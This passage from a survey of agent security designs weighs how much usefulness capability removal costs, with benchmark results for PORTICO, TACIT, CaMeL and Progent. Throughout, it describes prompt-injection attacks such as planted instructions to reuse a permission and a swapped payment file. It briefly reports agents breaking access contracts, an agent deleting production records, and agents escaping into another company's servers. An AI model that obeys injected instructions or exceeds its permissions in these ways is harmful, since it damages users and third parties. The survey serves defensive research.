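The last row covers changes to files and to the project's Git data, as well as network traffic. In each case, the model used its permission once for a proper purpose and then received a planted instruction to use it again.

The perfect split follows almost directly from the design, because only one of the two systems cancels handles and then refuses them. Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted test as a check that the protocol works, and says the live cases don't estimate how often such attacks would succeed. The ten matched runs are more informative. Canceling handles didn't interfere with the work, and the two versions behaved identically until the permission ended, so an operator who looked only at completed work would not have noticed which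 one left access behind.

Another comparison tested whether hiding unavailable actions from the model reduces forbidden attempts. One version of the system showed the model a broad menu of actions but enforced the same rules as PORTICO. Over 20 runs, that version blocked 84 forbidden attempts and PORTICO blocked 67, and neither let one through. In a smaller check outside that group of tasks, the broad-menu version blocked fewer attempts than PORTICO, 39 against 48. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that a shorter menu reduces forbidden attempts.

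PORTICO also did well in tests that put tempting but forbidden resources within the agent's reach. An agent with full access broke the contract in every run, and one in a coarse sandbox did so in 86% of runs. With PORTICO, none of 85 runs contained a violation. That result is less impressive than it looks, because the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what counted as a violation. The sandbox's 86% is more informative. The sandbox kept the agent in the workspace, but much of what the task didn't call for was in the workspace too. In 14 other tasks on real software projects, no agent did anything forbidden, even with full access, so those tasks show only that PORTICO can run on real code.

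In other tests, agents completed fewer runs when their permissions could be withdrawn. On ordinary coding tasks, they completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permissions. Agents that could not request anything beyond their initial access completed only 21% of runs. In tests on real projects, agents finished 31 of 42 runs with expiring permissions and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some failures came from contracts that ended access too early and gave the agent no way to renew it.

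PORTICO's own trusted base includes the monitor, the catalog of what each tool can do, and the system that runs the tools. A shell command that the catalog describes wrongly could get around the contract. Someone also has to write a contract for each task, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long that takes.

### Comparing the two trusted bases

Language-level removal and sandboxing both depend on a large amount of code working correctly. They differ in where that code is and what happens when it fails.

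| | TACIT | Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1,000 lines of library code, plus the Scala compiler and the Java runtime | For a container, the whole Linux kernel. For Firecracker, about 50,000 lines of Rust, plus the host kernel's support for virtual machines |
| How people can check it | Reading the library, and machine-checked proofs about the core of the type system | Testing and years of attacks, with full proofs only for small kernels such as seL4 |
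| What one fault gives away | Anything from one extra function to everything the process may do | Often the host machine and whatever else runs on it |

The 1,000 lines are the part that each new project is likely to change, and it helps that people can review them. But they don't make TACIT's trusted base smaller than a sandbox's. TACIT also needs an operating system, so on an ordinary computer its trusted base includes the same Linux kernel that a container relies on. It reduces the code that must be trusted only in that the agent's program can't make arbitrary requests to the kernel, so the program can reach fewer of the kernel's flaws.

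Sandboxes have been tested far more. Attackers and researchers have examined Linux and the major virtual machine monitors for decades, and cloud companies lose money when these fail. TACIT dates from 2026, and its main test so far has been its developers' own trials. Rexec and vm2 show that an untested language restriction may have many hidden flaws. However, TACIT's compiler checks each program before it runs and can report why it rejected one, and its type system has a precise rule that researchers can try to prove. No comparable rule defines a correct container configuration, which is partly why so many sandbox failures begin with a wrong setting.

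The consequences of a fault vary more for TACIT. If the library wrongly marks one harmless-looking function as safe, agents may gain only that function's powers. A flaw in the compiler's type checking could be much worse, because code that gets past the type checker runs in the library's process, with all of that process's permissions. Java's Security Manager once provided a second line of defense, but current versions of Java no longer have one. An operator who runs TACIT from a personal account with no sandbox would therefore rely on the compiler alone to protect everything in that account.

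A virtual machine around TACIT would limit that damage to the virtual machine and what it can reach. But it would not protect the confidential contracts. If the type checker wrongly accepted a program that printed one, the text would reach the agent's model through a connection the virtual machine has to allow.

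## What removal costs in usefulness

Removal has drawbacks even if every part of the trusted base works. The four-function agent can't finish a repair if it needs a package that isn't on its list. It may finish other repairs with a worse patch because it can't write a throwaway script to test a guess about the fault. Somebody also has to write the four functions, document them for the model and keep the package list current.

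Benchmarks count failed tasks, but they seldom show whether a task failed because the interface lacked something necessary or because the model used the interface badly. A better model can fix only the second problem. Benchmarks also leave out the time designers spend on the interface.

### TACIT and ordinary tool calls

Odersky and colleagues ran agents on two benchmarks, once with standard tool calls and once with TACIT, in which the agent writes typed Scala programs instead. In τ²-bench, simulated customers ask an airline or a shop for help, and the agent has to change their bookings or orders correctly. In SWE-bench Lite, the agent has to write a patch for each of 300 real software issues from GitHub.

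| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary tool calls | TACIT | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | +1.4 |
| τ²-bench, airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | +2.6 |
| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | +0.8 |
| τ²-bench, shop | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% | +3.7 |
| τ²-bench, shop | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% | +2.4 |
| τ²-bench, shop | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% | +0.9 |
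| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% | −1.7 |

The gains on τ²-bench are small, but they appear in all six comparisons, and each figure averages ten runs per task. Odersky and colleagues credit the typed interface, because TACIT's functions return records with named fields instead of raw data and the compiler's error messages help the model correct its mistakes.

On SWE-bench Lite, the agent fixed 125 of 300 issues with TACIT and 130 without it. Chance could easily produce a gap of several percentage points in either direction, so this difference hardly needs an explanation. Odersky and colleagues think it arises because general coding relies more on shell usage that is awkward to express through TACIT's functions, which is plausible.

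Writing typed code added little delay. On τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs needed another attempt, depending on the model and domain, and those usually compiled after one or two retries. The compiler checks a typical program in under a second, so most of the delay from a retry comes from the model writing a new version.

These results are weaker evidence about removal than they look. On τ²-bench, both agents had the same airline and shop functions, so TACIT changed how the agent requested actions but not which ones it could take. On SWE-bench Lite, TACIT's library included shell operations as well as file operations. The comparison therefore measures how much performance a model loses by having to write restricted Scala (apparently almost none for these models), but not how much an agent loses when a designer removes its shell.

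Even the finding about Scala may not carry over to other designs. Zhao and colleagues ran their system, LACUNA, on τ²-bench and describe its 76.0% as on par with the ordinary agent, but the ordinary agent scored 90.0% in their table. The difference is about 55 of 392 tasks. Much of it comes from the shop domain, where the score fell from 80.9% to 58.8%. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's programs there, or about seven per task.

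That model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with step-by-step reasoning switched off for both agents. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the overall gap was only four points, but both agents failed most tasks. On telephone-support tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of Flash-Lite's programs. Rejecting bad code keeps the agent safe but can also prevent it from completing its task. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen too little Scala in training.

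Protecting secrets seems to reduce an agent's usefulness very little if the task doesn't require reading them. In Odersky and colleagues' leak tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of its ordinary tasks with the secrets wrapped and 83.3% with them in plain text. MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% with them wrapped and 88.3% with them in plain text. Odersky and colleagues caution that Claude's improvement may come from their setup. Without the wrapper, Claude often exceeded its time or turn limit, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about a planted instruction.

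Neither benchmark includes long, open-ended work. τ²-bench provides functions written for its tasks, so an agent never needs a function that is missing. Users of a real assistant make requests that its designers didn't foresee. The models that Odersky and colleagues compared were also well behind the best of late 2026. Those newer models may write better Scala, but they may also get more out of an unrestricted shell.

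### The price of planning in advance

CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted data, restricts agents much more than TACIT does. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison with an undefended agent. It uses AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent and four specialists answer questions about industrial equipment, and excludes 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written. On the remaining 112 tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

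Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any security policies, so the whole loss in usefulness came from its way of planning. Most failures occurred because an agent learned from a tool's result that it needed a step its plan didn't include. An undefended agent would have made another call. In other cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a nearby range. The coordinator had written its program before seeing the answer, so it could continue with the wrong data without detecting the error. A user would probably prefer a plain failure to a result based on the wrong data.

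A planner can try to anticipate every outcome, but this makes its plans very long. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents' plans averaged 213 lines, with 41 tool calls and about 40 branches. Plans for AgentDojo's email, banking and similar tasks averaged 52 lines, with 5 calls and 4 branches.

On AgentDojo itself, the published figures don't line up neatly. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an undefended agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 78.4% of the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks. The LACUNA paper gives results for three protected designs with the same model:

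| AgentDojo domain, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 63.6% |

Subtracting these numbers from 78.4% would overstate how much usefulness protection removes, because they appear to measure work done during attacks, which can also disrupt an undefended agent. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of attacked runs (TACIT's banking result is 82 of 144). CaMeL's near-total failure in travel must be specific to the model used, because with o4-mini it completed 74.3% of the same runs. Odersky and colleagues' description of TACIT's usefulness as comparable to CaMeL's is fair for banking but not for office work, where, with o4-mini, CaMeL completed 81.4% and TACIT 52.9%.

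### Tasks that no policy would allow

CaMeL's policies add a further loss, and a more capable planner can't recover it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Turning the policies on reduced the number of completed runs from 32 of 48 to 18 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. A fall of nearly half with both models is hard to dismiss, although 16 tasks are too few for a precise estimate and the paper was comparing CaMeL with its own agent.

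The lost tasks include reasonable requests. For example, a user may ask an assistant to pay the bill in a file. The file is untrusted because somebody else wrote it, and a strict policy blocks payments based on untrusted data. A common attack has the same form as this request, so a rule that blocks the attack also blocks the request.

Garby and colleagues point to similar results in *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), which describes a system that checks an agent's code with Haskell's type system. On AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, the system completed 15 with its policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. Zhou and colleagues observe that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit", and suggest asking the user to confirm them. Confirmation would allow the agent to complete these tasks, but it would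 interrupt the user and bring back the careless approvals that removal was supposed to avoid.

Garby and colleagues instead let their agent's planner mark a particular value, such as the payment details in a file, as trusted before the agent reads any outside data. With this option, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with Qwen3.7-plus, up from 30 without it, and 31 with MiMo-v2.5, up from 26.

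The option also restored some of the risk. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs across three models. Both exploited a request to read a file and make the payment it described, after an attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. That failure rate may be acceptable in exchange for an assistant that can pay bills.

### Restricting calls instead of removing tools

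In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve more of the agent's usefulness by making the restrictions finer. A model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. A Slack rule, for example, might allow messages only to the user. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. Ordinary software applies any change that narrows the agent's permissions and holds back any change that widens them until somebody approves it.

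With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful as before. They simulated a careless user who approved every request for wider permissions. In their tests, 6% of rule changes needed approval, which is a manageable number of interruptions for most users.

One defense that Shi and colleagues compared with Progent is much closer to removal. A model chooses the tools a task requires, and the rest are taken away before the agent starts. This defense reduced usefulness more than Progent did and also let more attacks succeed. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the all-or-nothing choice, since an agent either loses the whole email tool or can send anything to anyone. If a tool the task needs is removed, the agent can't do the work, and any tool that remains is fully available to an attacker.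 It is more useful to give the agent a weaker version of the tool, as capability systems do through attenuation.

An agent's usefulness depends on when permissions are granted as well as how precisely they are chosen. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a fixed, narrow set of permissions blocked legitimate coding work, and granting further permissions on request made that work possible. A narrow interface for coding agents therefore needs a way for them to request more permissions.

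### Who writes the interface?

Every design in this family needs preparation that a shell agent doesn't. TACIT needs a shared library and, for each field of work, a set of functions and record types, which Odersky and colleagues say are about as long as the ordinary tool descriptions they replace. A team that already maintains a list of tools could therefore convert it with fairly little work, though somebody must know Scala's capture checking well enough to write the library.

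CaMeL needs more documentation than an ordinary agent. An ordinary agent can call a tool and work out the format from the result. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles the result without seeing it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of every tool's output before CaMeL performed reasonably. They call this a modest, one-time job, but a company that changes a tool, such as its booking system, will have to revise the descriptions and the policies that depend on them.

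Models can do part of this work. GPT-4o wrote Progent's rules for each task, and Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents can draft TACIT's functions from existing tool descriptions for people to review. The review is important because the type system will let the agent call any function in the interface, including one that the model should have left out and the reviewer missed.

None of these papers reports how many hours the interfaces took to build or how often they needed repair. This is a serious gap in the case for removal, because the continuing work caused more problems for both Java's Security Manager and Joe-E than the initial design did.

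### Do agents work better with a shell?

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), the CodeAct paper, provides the best-known evidence against fixed lists of tools. It compared agents that wrote Python with agents that requested tools one at a time in a structured format, using the same models, tasks and tools for both. Across 17 models, writing code raised the success rate by up to 20 percentage points.

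CodeAct, however, is evidence for letting agents write code, not for giving them unlimited power. An agent that writes a program can loop over a hundred files or use one result to choose the next call, without a separate request each time. TACIT and LACUNA keep that advantage because their agents also write programs. Their results on τ²-bench, which are also controlled comparisons, range from a gain of 3.7 points to a loss of 22.1 in a single domain. These results suggest that the benefit of writing code depends heavily on how well the model knows the language.

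Vercel, a web hosting company, has published a more direct argument for the shell. *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* (2025) describes an internal agent that answers questions about company data. Its developers had given it many specialized tools, then replaced most of them with a shell and files that describe the data. The old agent answered four of five test questions, and the new one answered all five, about 3.5 times as fast.

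Vercel's account is a case report, not a controlled comparison. Five questions are far too few to establish an advantage, and the developers changed how the agent found its information at the same time as they changed its tools. The account is still useful evidence about why narrow interfaces can go wrong. The developers had built the special tools to guide the model through the work, not to prevent harm, and a stronger model no longer needed the guidance. The new agent's shell also runs in a sandbox. Vercel's experience is a good argument against unnecessary tools, but it doesn't show that an agent needs permission to change a production database.

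None of these sources reports a controlled test comparing agents that have a full shell with agents that have a narrow interface designed for safety, over weeks of varied work. Such a test would come closest to measuring how much removing capabilities reduces a coding agent's usefulness.

### Will developers put the powers back?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that people won't be able to keep AI systems safe by limiting them to giving advice. A system that acts on its own is worth more to its owner because it doesn't have to wait for a human to approve each step. It can also learn better, because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. A company that restricts its systems will therefore tend to lose business to one that doesn't.

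Branwen was writing about whether AI systems should act at all, and the market has largely gone the way he argued. His argument also applies to individual powers. If a rival's agent can pay a bill from a file and yours can't, customers will notice the missing feature long before they notice that your agent avoids a risk.

Current practice fits this prediction fairly well. Developers who found Java's permissions tedious granted all of them. When a command fails inside Claude's sandbox, Claude can ask to rerun it outside. OpenAI removed live internet access from training but restores it when its staff start using a model, because they need the model to do real work. Serious incidents have led developers to restrict access instead. Replit separated its development and production databases only after an agent deleted a customer's records, and OpenAI cut off live internet access after two escapes.

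Supporters of removal can reply that it reduces usefulness less than it used to. A few years ago, models struggled with unusual languages, but they can now write typed Scala from a short set of instructions and help draft the interfaces. CaMeL also lost less usefulness with the two strongest models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests. If a restricted agent does nearly as well as an unrestricted one, a developer has little reason to restore the removed capabilities.

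This reply is convincing for services with a stable set of tasks, such as an airline's customer support, where a shell would add little. It is weaker for open-ended work. Better models will write better plans and fewer programs that fail to compile, but they can't complete a task that the policy forbids. They may also find more uses for a shell, so the restricted agent could fall further behind an unrestricted one even as it improves.

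### When are five lost tasks worth it?

Suppose that removing a power costs an operator 5 tasks in every 300, as in TACIT's result on SWE-bench Lite. Removal pays if it lowers the expected loss from incidents over those 300 tasks by more than the 5 tasks are worth. If *V* is the value of a completed task, *L* is the cost of an incident, and *d* is the amount by which removal lowers the chance of an incident on each task, the condition is

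300 × *d* × *L* > 5 × *V*.

The following figures are invented. They assume that removal prevents one incident in every 2,000 tasks, or 0.15 incidents per 300.

| | Routine office assistant | Agent with production access |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one task | $20 | $200 |
| Value of the 5 lost tasks | $100 | $1,000 |
| Cost of one incident | $500 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected loss avoided over 300 tasks | $75 | $150,000 |
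| Does removal pay? | No, narrowly | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Smallest reduction in risk that would justify it | 1 incident in 1,500 tasks | 1 incident in 300,000 tasks |

The last row is the most useful because nobody has a reliable estimate of how often agents cause serious incidents. The operator of the production agent can justify removal without one, as long as they believe it prevents more than one $1 million incident per 300,000 tasks. For the office assistant, the operator would need to know the risk quite accurately to decide.

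The threshold is higher for a form of removal that loses more tasks. CaMeL's average loss with the two strongest models, 13.4 points, would be about 40 tasks in 300. Losing those tasks would cost the assistant's operator $800, so that operator should clearly decline the removal. The production agent's operator should still accept it, even though the loss would be $8,000.

Other safeguards also change the answer, because the benefit of removal includes only losses they would not have prevented. If backups and a good sandbox cut the cost of a production incident from $1,000,000 to $20,000, removal avoids an expected loss of $3,000 per 300 tasks. That still justifies giving up 5 tasks, but not 40. The cost of building the interface also begins to matter. At a net gain of $2,000 per 300 tasks, a $30,000 interface would take 4,500 tasks to pay for itself.

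The calculation also depends on whose losses the operator counts. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face had to clean them up, not OpenAI. Suppose the production agent's incident still costs $1,000,000, but the operator bears only $5,000 of it. Removing the power then saves the operator an expected $750 and loses it $1,000 worth of work. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore restore the power, even though the total expected loss, including other people's, is $150,000.
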